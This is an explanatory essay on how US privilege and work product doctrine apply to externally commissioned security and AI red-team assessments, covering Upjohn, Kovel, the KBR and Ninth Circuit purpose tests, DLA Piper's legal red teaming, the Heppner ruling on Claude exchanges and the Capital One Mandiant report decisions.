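# Legal privilege and confidentiality when companies commission external risk assessments

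## How an outside risk assessment comes to be commissioned by lawyers

An external assessment is an examination of a company's security or safety by people outside the company, at the company's request. The firm or team that carries it out, called the assessor, may look for the cause of a break-in, weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, or harmful things that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Often the company hires a law firm, which directs the assessor and receives the findings. In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit must generally hand over relevant documents, but it may withhold certain communications with its lawyers and certain material prepared for litigation. Having a law firm direct the assessor lets the company argue that the assessment falls under one of those exceptions. A court can reject that argument, as one did in 2020 when it ordered the bank Capital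 One to give the people suing it a report on the theft of customer data.

The practice is best documented for breach investigations, in which specialists reconstruct how intruders got into a computer system and what they took. Other assessments take place before anything has gone wrong. In a penetration test, the assessor attacks the company's systems with permission to find ways in. In an audit, the assessor compares the company's controls with a standard or a set of legal duties. AI red-teaming applies the idea of penetration testing to AI models. Testers write prompts designed to get past a model's rules and filters, and record any harmful or unlawful outputs. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests whether a model could give someone real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Assessors who work on AI systems are usually called evaluators.

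### From the first call to the finished report

A company that suspects a breach increasingly calls a lawyer before it calls a security firm. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, describe lawyers who market themselves as "breach coaches" and coordinate the entire response. Many insurers that cover cyber incidents give their customers an emergency number, which often connects them to a law firm. The security company CrowdStrike reported that lawyers directed about half of its investigations in 2020.

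The next step is a contract. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed breach lawyers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and almost all of them recommended a three-party agreement between the company, the law firm and the assessor. Under such an agreement, the assessor works at the law firm's direction to help it give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. The law firm usually has a large say in choosing the assessor, and it defines what the assessor will examine. One lawyer's firm now sometimes hires the assessor without the company as a party, and advises clients to pay from the legal budget rather than the IT budget. These details matter because a court deciding whether an assessment served a legal or a business purpose may look at who hired the assessor, who supervised the work, who paid and who read the result.

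During the work, the assessor can usually ask the company's technicians directly for system access or log files, but the lawyers expect to be on any call about what went wrong. The findings then go to the law firm, which decides who else sees them. Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed limited high-level discussions to a small group of decision-makers at the client.

Many people outside that group have reasons to want the findings. Engineers need them to make repairs, executives to decide what to spend, and directors to oversee the executives. An insurer wants to know which defences worked, and a regulator wants to know whether the company met its duties. Customers and the public may want to know whether the product is safe, and anyone suing the company wants to know what it did wrong. The law firm has to consider all of these readers together, because showing the findings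 to one can make it harder to refuse another. Lawyers also worry that a report given to an outsider will leak, lead an insurer to deny a claim or prompt a regulatory investigation.

It is simpler for a security or safety team to hire the assessor directly. The team sets the questions, pays from its own budget and gets the report. It can pass the report to the engineers the same day, or use it to ask senior management for money. But a report commissioned this way is an ordinary business record, and the company will have a hard time withholding it in court.

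Three practising lawyers, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommend the same arrangement for AI systems in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. They advise companies to have an outside law firm retain the red team and an attorney direct it. In their view, the engagement letter should specify that the work will help the lawyers advise on liability. A different vendor should do any testing for business purposes, and only employees who need the findings should see them. They wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and noted that no court had yet ruled on privilege for red-teaming. Their advice is weak evidence of what AI developers actually do. It also focuses on risks with a clear legal side, such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring. They expected privilege to be harder to claim for tests of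 general performance with no defined regulatory context, and some evaluations of dangerous capabilities may fit that description better.

### Why a company fears a written finding

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The U.S. Courts' *Discovery* lists the usual tools as depositions (questioning a witness in person before trial), interrogatories (written questions), requests for admissions and requests for documents. In federal court, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets a party obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The material need not be admissible at trial. A security report that bears on the dispute easily meets this test,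 so a company that wants to withhold it has to find an exception.

A frank risk assessment can be used as evidence against the company that commissioned it. Many legal claims depend on whether the company knew of a risk, or should have known, and what it did next. A dated report in which an outside expert describes a weakness is strong evidence that the company knew or should have known. If the company did little afterwards, the report also helps to show that its response was inadequate.

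The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, recently brought a case that follows this pattern. It concerns Illuminate Education, which sells software that schools use for attendance, testing and student records. The National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Illuminate for Data Breach of $10M Students' Data* (2025) dates the complaint and proposed settlement to December 1, 2025. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* alleges that Illuminate hired a vendor for annual security assessments. In January 2020 the vendor found several major vulnerabilities, including weak control over user accounts, recommended repairs and gave the company an overall grade of "C". In February 2021 it found that the account controls were still weak. In late December 2021 an intruder got in with the access keys of an employee who had left in April 2018, and compromised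 the personal information of more than 10.1 million students.

The FTC used the first assessment to argue that Illuminate had been "on notice" since at least January 2020. These are allegations in a case that settled. Even without the vendor's reports, the agency could have argued that Illuminate was careless to leave a former employee's keys working for more than three years. With them, it could also specify when the company knew and show that the warning concerned the same kind of weakness the intruder later used. Hiring the vendor through a law firm probably would not have changed much. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that courts rarely shield tests and audits done before a breach, because the company cannot yet reasonably expect a lawsuit and the work is mostly ordinary business.

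Recommendations worry lawyers even more than descriptions do. One lawyer told the interviewers about wanting to avoid a case in which a report proposes nine measures, the client adopts three, and a second incident then occurs that one of the other six would have stopped. The company may have had good reasons for not adopting the six, such as cost or a poor fit with its systems, but it would have to explain them to a court after the harm had occurred.

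Lawyers fear written reports partly because they can contain mistakes. In one investigation, a chief executive immediately concluded that the intruders had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the incident had begun before anyone compromised that machine. Lawyers also complained that some assessors exaggerate, filling their reports with red warnings to sell more services. An early guess or inflated rating looks as authoritative to an opponent as a sound finding. But a written report can help a company that behaved well, and some lawyers ask for one when they expect a regulator to want proof that the company responded properly.

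This problem is worse for AI developers because good red-teaming produces a long written record of the testers' prompts, the model's outputs, the fixes they tried and their conclusions. Eichen and colleagues point out that an opponent could use this record to show that the developer knew of a flaw, especially if the developer tested the system and cannot show that it acted on the results. They think this discourages developers from keeping the records that engineers need.

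### What a company may withhold

Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. For example, a hospital's lawyer may ask the head of IT which patient files an intruder opened, in order to advise whether the hospital must notify the patients. The hospital may withhold both the question and the answer. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege exists because a lawyer can advise well only when fully informed, and clients speak more frankly when they need not fear disclosure. The privilege can also extend to an outside expert the lawyer relies on to give the advice, which is the main reason to have a law firm hire the assessor.

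Work product protection covers material that a party, its lawyer or its consultant prepares because of expected litigation. If customers threaten to sue over stolen data, and the company's law firm asks an assessor to estimate how many records the thieves copied to help value the claims, the company may ordinarily withhold the estimate. Under Rule 26, an opponent can still obtain such material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, but the court must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories from disclosure. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, opponents in breach cases will seldom be able to show this, because they can often get the event logs and network diagrams and have their own expert study them.

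A company that withholds a report under either protection must claim that protection expressly and describe the report in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. The other side therefore usually learns that the report exists, and can ask the judge to order its release.

Privilege protects communications but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. Upjohn was a drug manufacturer whose accountants had found questionable payments to foreign officials. Its lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed dozens of employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers and the lawyers' notes. The Supreme Court let the company withhold the questionnaire answers, but the government could still ask the same employees about the payments and had already interviewed some 25 of them. A company therefore cannot hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer, though an opponent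 cannot get a lawyer's notes simply because they contain facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who misread *Upjohn* as allowing this and demanded the notes of a Colorado county's lawyer.

Suppose a privileged red-team report records that an AI model will write working code for breaking into a common type of router. The people suing the developer cannot have the report, but they can ask the developer's engineers under oath whether the model does this. Eichen and colleagues hold that such questions are allowed even if the engineers learned the fact only from the report.

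In *Upjohn*, the justices reasoned that privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the conversation with the lawyer had never taken place. This is persuasive when managers already know what they did, but less so when the assessor discovered the fact, perhaps after weeks of work on logs or test prompts. The opponent then has to guess what to ask, find one of the few employees who read the report, or pay to repeat the work. The opponent may also be unable to question the assessor, because Rule 26 ordinarily bars a party from questioning an expert whom the other side hired in anticipation of litigation and does not plan to call as a witness.

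Waiver is the loss of a protection, usually by disclosing the protected material or relying on it in court. If a company sends its privileged breach report to a large customer as reassurance, it may lose the privilege, and someone suing the company could then demand the report. Work product protection is harder to waive and may survive disclosure to anyone who is not an adversary. Even sharing a summary carries some risk, because a court may decide that fairness requires the company to release the rest. Eichen and colleagues therefore consider it safest to give regulators and the public nothing from a privileged red-teaming exercise, or only something minimal and high-level.

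People often confuse privilege with a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract not to disclose information. If an evaluator promises an AI developer not to publish its findings without consent and then does so, the developer can sue for breach of contract. But the agreement binds only those who signed it, and it does not by itself override a court order to produce the findings.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, such as an unpublished method of training a model. The law gives its owner a remedy against people who take or use it improperly. In discovery, the owner can also ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Under Rule 26, a judge who finds good cause may forbid disclosure of a trade secret altogether or allow it only in a specified way, for instance to the opposing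 lawyers and their experts. A developer that fails to establish privilege for a red-team report may therefore still keep it from competitors and the press, even though the people suing it can read the whole report.

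## When an outside expert's report counts as part of legal advice

A company that wants to keep a report from its opponents altogether often claims attorney-client privilege. The claim is awkward because the assessor is neither the lawyer nor the client.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) wrote that the privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, are meant to be confidential and are kept so, and have a legal purpose. Courts read these requirements narrowly because every successful claim removes relevant evidence from a case.

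A company communicates with its lawyers through its people, and the appeals court in *Upjohn* had limited the privilege to the "control group", the senior people who would decide how to act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit in 1981 because junior staff often know the facts a lawyer needs, and their conduct can get the company into legal trouble. Upjohn's employees had answered the lawyers' questions about their own jobs on their superiors' instructions, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential. The Court noted these facts but declined to turn them into a general rule. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Chief Justice Rehnquist & Attorney-Client Privilege* describes the opinion as still the definitive one for companies in federal litigation.

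Suppose a lawyer advising an AI developer on liability asks one of its engineers how often users get past a model's filters. *Upjohn* covers the engineer's answer, but it does not clearly cover the same answer from an outside red team, whose members work for another firm. To protect that answer, companies rely on *United States v. Kovel*, a case about an accountant.

### The accountant as interpreter

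Kovel was a former tax agent who worked for a law firm specialising in tax. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, asked Kovel why Hopps had sent him a statement of his assets and liabilities. Kovel refused to answer, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. On appeal, Kovel argued that his job at a law firm made everything clients told him privileged, while the government argued that nothing a client told an accountant could be privileged. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected both positions in an opinion by Judge Friendly (*United States v. Kovel*, 1961).

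Friendly began with a client who speaks a foreign language. A lawyer might have an interpreter interview this client and then summarize the interview for the lawyer, perhaps drawing on the interpreter's own knowledge. Friendly saw no good reason to protect a literal translation but not this summary. He added that accounting is a foreign language to almost all lawyers in some cases. A client who tells an accountant a complicated tax story so that the accountant can explain it to the lawyer should therefore keep the privilege.

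Applied to an external assessment, the argument has four premises:

1. The company wants legal advice from its lawyer.
2. The lawyer needs an expert to make sense of the technical facts.
3. The assessor does that job for the lawyer, and the company is not simply after the assessor's own advice.
4. Everyone involved keeps the exchange confidential.

If all four hold, the company's exchanges with the assessor are part of its exchanges with the lawyer, and the privilege covers them.

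After a breach, a company can easily show that it wants legal advice, because its lawyer has to say whether the law requires it to notify customers, and the answer may depend on which files the intruder copied. Before anything has gone wrong, there may be no legal question. Whether a product is secure is a question for engineers until someone identifies a legal duty that the product might fail to meet.

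The lawyer's need for an expert is harder to judge, because courts disagree about what kind of need counts. Friendly asked only that the accountant's presence be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation between client and lawyer. The same court was later stricter in the case summarised in Lexplug's *United States v. Ackert*, where a company's lawyer had talked to an investment banker to get information he needed for his advice. The court held that the privilege did not cover those conversations, because it protects communications between client and lawyer, not every communication that proves important to the lawyer's advice. McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) also describes a narrow privilege, which covers the client's own agents only if the client needs them to communicate with the lawyer. Those agents are usually just translators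 or interpreters.

Comparing assessors to interpreters raises a serious problem, because an interpreter passes on what the client already knows, while a penetration tester finds a security flaw that nobody at the company knew about. The comparison works fairly well for breach investigations, where the expert can be said to translate the company's server logs for a lawyer who cannot read them. It works less well for a red team that spends weeks producing new outputs from a model, because most of what the team reports never came from the client.

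Most disputes are likely to depend on whether the company wanted the lawyer's advice or the expert's. Friendly wrote that no privilege exists if the client seeks only an accounting service, or "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's". He also warned that lawyers could not create a privilege by putting "accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls". If the company would have bought the same report from the same assessor and given it to the same engineers even without a lawyer, the lawyer's role looks like a formality. A report that ends with a list of recommended repairs is especially hard to present as a translation for the lawyer's benefit.

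Confidentiality mostly depends on whom the company later shows the report to, but the contract with the assessor matters too. Morvillo Abramowitz (2002), a law firm writing about accountants, advised that the engagement letter in a Kovel arrangement should list the expert's tasks and require confidentiality. Courts consider the actual relationships, whatever the letter says, but the firm warned that not having one can be "devastating" when the expert's role is unclear or the expert has worked for the client before. It cited a then-recent case in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied privilege for documents that an accounting firm had created or received about a merger. An AI developer that regularly uses one evaluator, and then has its law firm hire that evaluator for a sensitive test, would face the same doubts about the evaluator's role.

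The order of events also matters. Under *Kovel*, a client's conversation with an accountant may be privileged if the client went first to a lawyer who then brought in the accountant, but not if the client talked to his own accountant first, even if he later consults a lawyer about the same thing. Friendly conceded that this distinction might seem "rather arbitrary". The rule gives a company with a suspected breach a good reason to call its lawyer before its security firm. In *Kovel* itself, the record did not show how Hopps had come to deal with the accountant instead of the lawyer, so the court sent the case back for a judge to find out.

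### When a report has two purposes

Friendly's opinion does not settle whether privilege applies when a client wants both legal advice and a technical service from the same piece of work. Most external assessments serve both purposes, because the lawyer wants to know whether the company is liable and the engineers want to know what to fix. Lawyers call the result a dual-purpose document, and federal courts disagree about how important the legal purpose must be for the document to be privileged.

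The test most favourable to companies comes from a fraud case against Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a defence contractor. A whistleblower accused KBR of inflating costs and taking kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq, and demanded the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, because regulations and company policy required such investigations and KBR would have investigated whether or not it wanted legal advice. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed. It held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2014) that the privilege applies if obtaining or giving legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The privilege also covers communications with non-lawyers who act as the lawyers' agents.

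*Righting the Ship*, a note on the case by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, quotes a passage under which the privilege can apply even if a statute or regulation required the compliance programme behind the investigation. An AI developer could cite this passage if a law obliged it to test its models. But the developer would still have to show that it wanted a lawyer's advice, because testing a model to comply with the law is different from seeking that advice.

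Perkins Coie's *The Purpose, A Purpose?* (2021) ranks the tests for privilege by strictness. The loosest protects communications made "because of" expected litigation. A stricter one requires legal advice to be "a" primary purpose, and the strictest requires it to be "the" primary purpose. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where several leading AI developers are based, adopted a primary-purpose test in *In re Grand Jury* (2022), an amended opinion in a tax case it first decided in 2021. It left open whether "a" primary purpose might be enough. The judges thought that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the KBR case, which concerned corporate internal investigations, had less force for tax advice. They also thought that the choice between "a" and "the" would change the result in only a narrow range of cases, and that theirs was not one of them. A case comment in the *New York University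 Law Review*, *In re Grand Jury* (2022), points out that they never explicitly rejected the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

A company might commission a report 60 percent for its engineers and 40 percent for its lawyers, although courts do not measure purposes this way. The report is not privileged if legal advice must be its primary purpose, but it probably is if legal advice need only be a significant purpose. If the split were 95 to 5, the report would not be privileged under either test. The Ninth Circuit may be right that the choice of test affects the result for few tax documents. The choice seems more likely to matter for external assessments, since lawyers and engineers often need the same findings for different decisions.

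Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021), a blog entry with later updates, records that the Supreme Court took the case in October 2022 and heard argument in January 2023. The justices dismissed it that month without deciding it, which left both approaches in place. A company commissioning an assessment rarely knows which court will hear a future lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer will plan for the strictest test. State law can also govern privilege when the claims arise under state law, as many claims over stolen data do.

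### A penetration test ordered by the general counsel

Suppose a company's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, hires an outside firm to run a penetration test. The company has this test done every spring, and a customer contract requires it. The report lists 14 weaknesses by severity and recommends a repair for each, and the security team spends the summer making the repairs.

This claim would probably fail. The company would have bought the test even without the general counsel, and it was engineers who needed the report. A court that required legal advice to be the primary purpose would readily order the report's release. Even under the D.C. Circuit's standard, the company would need to identify a specific legal question that the report helped answer. It could cite the KBR case to argue that a routine or compulsory exercise can still be privileged. But KBR's lawyers were investigating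 an accusation of fraud, and finding out whether someone broke the law is already close to legal advice, whereas an annual test measures how well a network resists attack. The likely outcome fits the finding by Schwarcz and colleagues that courts rarely shield tests done before a breach.

In a second version of the facts, a regulator has asked whether the company's remote-access system meets a particular security rule, and the general counsel does not know. She hires an assessor to test only that system and explain the results to her, and she uses them in a memo on whether the company complies. The privilege claim is much stronger here because she has a real legal question that she cannot answer without technical help. An opponent could still argue, as in *Ackert*, that the assessor supplied new information rather than translating anything the client had said. The engineers' own records of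 the repairs would probably remain ordinary business documents in either version.

### Legal red teaming

Some law firms now test AI systems themselves. DLA Piper sells a service it calls legal red teaming, in which lawyers and technologists try to make a model produce outputs that could expose its owner to legal claims. As an example of the risk, the firm cites a New York City chatbot that told users landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, although city law forbids landlords to refuse tenants for that reason. An engineer reading that answer might not have noticed the error.

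*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the firm's method. Lawyers first identify which areas of law apply to the product and sort the risks into categories. A shopping assistant, for example, needs categories for consumer protection and product liability but generally not for insurance law. The lawyers then write prompts meant to draw out unlawful answers, asking the same question in different ways as they would when questioning a witness. They score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and record their reasons.

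A second AI model generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. Another model, trained on the lawyers' scores and explanations, grades the answers, and the lawyers check a sample of its grades. The firm reports the riskiest answers to the developers and deployers, who can add technical safeguards and have the system tested again. By June 2024 DLA Piper had used or was using the method on tools in development at four global brands. These engagements show how companies test particular products, but they provide little evidence of how the leading AI developers commission evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

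The case for privilege is stronger when lawyers test a model themselves than it is for an annual penetration test, because deciding whether a model's answer breaks the law is legal work. *Kovel* was about a lawyer who cannot understand the facts without an expert, whereas here the lawyer is the expert. Eichen and colleagues say that having outside lawyers perform the tests gives the clearest path to privilege. Their example is copyright, where a lawyer has to judge whether a model's output is substantially similar to a protected work.

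The protection would probably not cover everything the exercise produces. A memo telling the client which answers may break which laws is among the clearest candidates for privilege, and the lawyers' written reasons for their scores also have a strong claim to it. The raw prompts and answers are less certain, because a lawyer typing questions into a client's chatbot is not obviously communicating with the client. An opponent may also be able to find the unlawful advice by using the chatbot.

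The way the firm markets the service could also hurt its clients in court. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) says that its teams look for reputational risks, and that they have drawn political and brand-related statements out of clients' chatbots that could have made headlines. A company may well want to know about such statements, but whether they are embarrassing is not a legal question. The firm has also allied with Scale AI, which does technical red teaming, to combine both kinds of testing in one engagement. It presents the combined service as a way to manage risk and help the business get value from AI. This is the opposite of the separation Eichen and colleagues recommend. An opponent could quote the brochure to argue that the client had bought a product test.

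There are good technical reasons to test often, but doing so can weaken a claim to privilege. DLA Piper reports that data science teams often believed a change had not affected a system's safeguards, when testing showed that the model's behaviour had changed. Replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, could weaken the filters. The firm therefore advises clients to test at regular intervals and to budget for testing as part of development. The more closely a client follows this advice, the more its tests resemble routine quality control, and Eichen and colleagues warn that a lawyer's involvement does not make routine work privileged.

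Blair and colleagues also promote legal red teaming as a third-party evaluation that can build trust with users and others. To get that benefit, a client has to tell people something about the results, and every disclosure puts the privilege at risk.

### A chatbot's analysis, passed to counsel

Employees can now get a risk analysis without hiring anyone. For example, a safety engineer at an AI company might paste test results into a public chatbot, ask how serious the risks are, and send the answer to the company's lawyer. The company would want to treat the analysis as part of a request for legal advice.

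Bradley Heppner made a similar argument in a criminal case in New York. Prosecutors had charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write reports on his possible defence, without any suggestion from his lawyers. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged because he had included information from his lawyers, had written the documents in order to talk to his lawyers, and had later shared the contents with them.

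In February 2026, Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim that his exchanges with Claude were privileged, in what he believed was the first ruling in the country on the question. Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not between client and lawyer. They were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. He decided it depended on whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, not on whether he later showed the results to his lawyers. Sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. If Heppner had typed privileged information into Claude, he had waived the privilege in it. The documents were not protected as work product either, because the lawyers had not asked for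 them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

The confidentiality reasoning is the most doubtful part of the ruling. Paul, Weiss' *S.D.N.Y. Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* notes that many organisations' privacy policies allow disclosure to regulators and other third parties. Taken literally, the reasoning could threaten privilege for documents that a client drafts for a lawyer in ordinary online software. But the ruling does not depend on it, because Rakoff held that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the decision with a Michigan federal court's ruling about a self-represented litigant who had used ChatGPT.

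On the facts supposed here, the safety engineer's chatbot analysis would probably not be privileged. The engineer consulted the chatbot before the lawyer, and that order defeats a claim under *Kovel*. But *Upjohn* could still protect the covering email if the engineer wrote it to get legal advice for the company. Heppner was a defendant acting for himself rather than for a company, so that question did not arise in his case.

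The result might be different if the company's lawyer had told the engineer to run the analysis. Rakoff remarked that Claude "might arguably" then have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, and he cited *Kovel*. The remark was not necessary to his decision and does not bind other courts. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* suggests that *Kovel* may be the best way to protect such work, provided the lawyer's direction is real and documented. Using a private tool with strict confidentiality terms would also help. Even then, an opponent could argue that the engineer wanted the chatbot's view of the safety risk and would have asked for it even without the lawyer's direction.

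The Washington Legal Foundation lists other questions that the ruling left open, including whether a lawyer's own use of AI to prepare work product is protected. The answer matters for legal red teaming, where an AI model writes many of the prompts and grades most of the answers.

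## The Capital One decision and the work product test

A report that does not count as part of legal advice may still qualify as work product. Companies usually claim this protection in disputes over breach reports, and Capital One relied on it alone. It suits an outside assessor better than attorney-client privilege does. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* covers, in Rule 26(b)(3), documents that a party's consultant prepares "in anticipation of litigation or for trial", so the company does not have to argue that the assessor works like an interpreter.

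The phrase "in anticipation of litigation" is hard to apply because most breach reports serve both business and legal purposes. Courts have to decide whether the expected lawsuits were the reason for a report.

### Would the company have bought the report anyway?

The federal court in eastern Virginia, where Capital One's customers sued, uses a test from an insurance case, *RLI Insurance Co. v. Conseco* (2007). The judge asks two questions:

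1. When the company commissioned the document, was a lawsuit a real likelihood, or merely a possibility?
2. Without the prospect of a lawsuit, would the company have ended up with essentially the same document?

The company must prove that a lawsuit was likely and that, without that prospect, it would not have had much the same document. The test builds on *National Union v. Murray Sheet Metal*, a 1992 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The court held that a party must have prepared the document "because of" litigation. If the document also had a business use, the judge must identify the "driving force" behind it.

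Perkins Coie ranks "because of" as the loosest of the tests it compares, but the Virginia version is demanding. Suppose a chain of shops loses its customers' card numbers and wants a report both to defend itself in court and to prevent another theft. If either reason alone would have led it to hire an assessor, the report does not qualify, even though the lawsuit is a real reason for it, because the chain would have bought the report anyway. The law firm Sidley writes in its summary of the Capital One ruling that it is not enough for litigation to have also been a reason. Traub Lieberman, another law firm, notes that documents prepared to satisfy a regulator do not qualify either.

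A company can therefore meet the work product test by showing that it would have commissioned no report without the lawsuit, which is hard to believe of a business that has just been hacked. Or it can show that the report would have been substantially different, perhaps because its engineers were getting what they needed from someone else.

### Capital One's contracts with Mandiant

Capital One signed a master services agreement with the security company Mandiant on November 30, 2015, followed by a series of statements of work, including one dated January 7, 2019. Mandiant agreed to help the bank respond to security incidents, analyse logs and malware, assist with repairs, and write a final report. The bank paid a retainer so that it could call on Mandiant's experts immediately. According to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020), the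 bank classed that retainer in February 2019 as a "Business Critical" expense, not a "Legal" one.

According to Stark (2020), a former head of internet enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Capital One established on July 19, 2019, that an outsider had obtained personal information about its credit card customers and applicants. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On July 24, Capital One, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a letter agreement for the same three kinds of service, on the payment terms of the January statement of work. The main change was that Mandiant would now take directions from Debevoise and deliver its findings to the firm. An addendum two days later added penetration testing.

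The bank announced the theft on July 29. It affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, and the intruder obtained about 140,000 Social Security numbers. The first lawsuit came the next day, and more than 60 class actions followed.

Mandiant issued its report on September 4, 2019. Debevoise gave it to the bank's legal department and board of directors. Copies also reached about fifty employees, the auditor Ernst & Young and four federal regulators: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Reserve Board, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Capital One paid for the work first from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget. In December, it reclassified the cost as a legal expense.

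### The magistrate judge's order

When the customers asked for the report, Capital One refused to produce it. On May 26, 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over. The law firm Severson reproduces long extracts from his opinion.

Anderson readily accepted that the bank expected substantial claims when Mandiant started work in July. But the bank lost because it offered no evidence that the lawsuits had changed what it did. Without them, it might still have called in Mandiant under the January contract and received a written account of how the hacker got in. The bank could show only that lawyers had directed the work and received the report first, and Anderson wrote that hiring outside lawyers "does not, by itself, turn a document into work product".

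The list of people who received the report further weakened Capital One's claim to work product protection. The bank did not explain why each person had received a copy, or whether it had stopped them from passing the report on. One entry was a general email box for the corporate governance office, and the judge could not tell who had access to it. The bank had given the report to one employee for a "2nd line business need". Staff expected to use it for disclosures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate financial reporting. During the investigation, Mandiant had also confirmed facts for Ernst & Young so that the auditor could conclude that the breach had not affected the bank's controls over its accounts. These were all ordinary business uses, and some would have arisen even if nobody had sued.

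Two earlier cases persuaded Anderson, and Mandiant was the assessor in both. In the 2017 Oregon case of the health insurer Premera, Mandiant was already working on the company's systems when it found malware. Premera then hired lawyers and amended the contract so that the lawyers supervised Mandiant, but did not change the scope of the work. In the case of Dominion Dental, which the Virginia court decided in 2019, the company had signed its agreement with Mandiant almost a year before it discovered the breach. The company submitted a sworn statement that the report would have looked different without the threat of litigation. The court did not believe it, because the descriptions of Mandiant's services before and after the breach were almost identical.

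### The appeal to the district judge

Capital One objected to the order, but Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld it on June 25. His opinion, *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), deals with three arguments.

Capital One argued that when a company commissions a report after an event that makes lawsuits likely, a judge should not ask whether it would have commissioned a similar report without the prospect of litigation. On that view, almost any report on a serious breach would be protected, because lawsuits nearly always follow one. Trenga pointed out that Capital One had endorsed the two-question test earlier in the case. He also read *National Union* as requiring both questions, since the Fourth Circuit had continued its analysis after finding that litigation was foreseeable.

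The bank also argued that Debevoise had changed what Mandiant did. It said a report for the business would have concentrated on repairs, whereas this one examined causes that mattered for legal liability. Trenga found the argument "hollow", because the contracts described the same services and Mandiant had already agreed to investigate the causes of the break-in. Capital One pointed to a report by its own cybersecurity team, which he described as relatively short and somewhat conclusory. There was no indication that Mandiant would have written something similar without Debevoise. The lawyers may well have influenced the investigation, but a contract listing different tasks would have been much better evidence of that than their presence.

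Finally, Capital One objected to Anderson's reliance on the report's wide circulation. Trenga replied that a company's later use of a report can show why the company wanted it. Anderson had used the circulation only as evidence of purpose, not as a reason to remove protection the report already had.

Trenga concluded that the bank had simply arranged to get through Debevoise the information Mandiant was already under contract to give it directly. He ordered the bank to give the customers a copy of the report under the protective order in the case, which let their lawyers use the report without making it public.

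The bank also warned that the ruling was "unworkable", especially for heavily regulated companies, which would either stop keeping a security firm on retainer or have to hire an unfamiliar one during an emergency. Stark agreed, comparing the result to telling a heart patient to avoid his usual cardiologist after a heart attack. Trenga answered in a footnote that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or investigation teams.

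This answer is only partly convincing. Hiring a different vendor is one of the costs the bank was complaining about. Having the usual vendor assign a separate team with separate tasks is a better suggestion, since the company keeps a firm that knows its systems. But the company would be paying for two pieces of work, and Trenga did not consider whether the lawyers' needs would justify the expense. He also did not explain how a company could show that the two teams' findings differed when both investigated the same break-in.

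### What the two judges left open

Trenga described work product as the only issue before him, so he did not decide whether attorney-client privilege could have covered the report under *Kovel*. Neither judge decided whether the bank would have lost work product protection by showing the report to regulators and its auditor, though Anderson thought the customers' argument "may have some merit". They also did not decide whether the customers needed the report badly enough to obtain it even if it had qualified as work product. Sidley notes that Anderson left open whether material related to the report could be work product.

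The consumer cases ended in a class settlement, and no appeals court decided these questions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) records that the court approved the settlement after a hearing that September. The decision on the Mandiant report therefore remains the view of one trial court, which judges elsewhere may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

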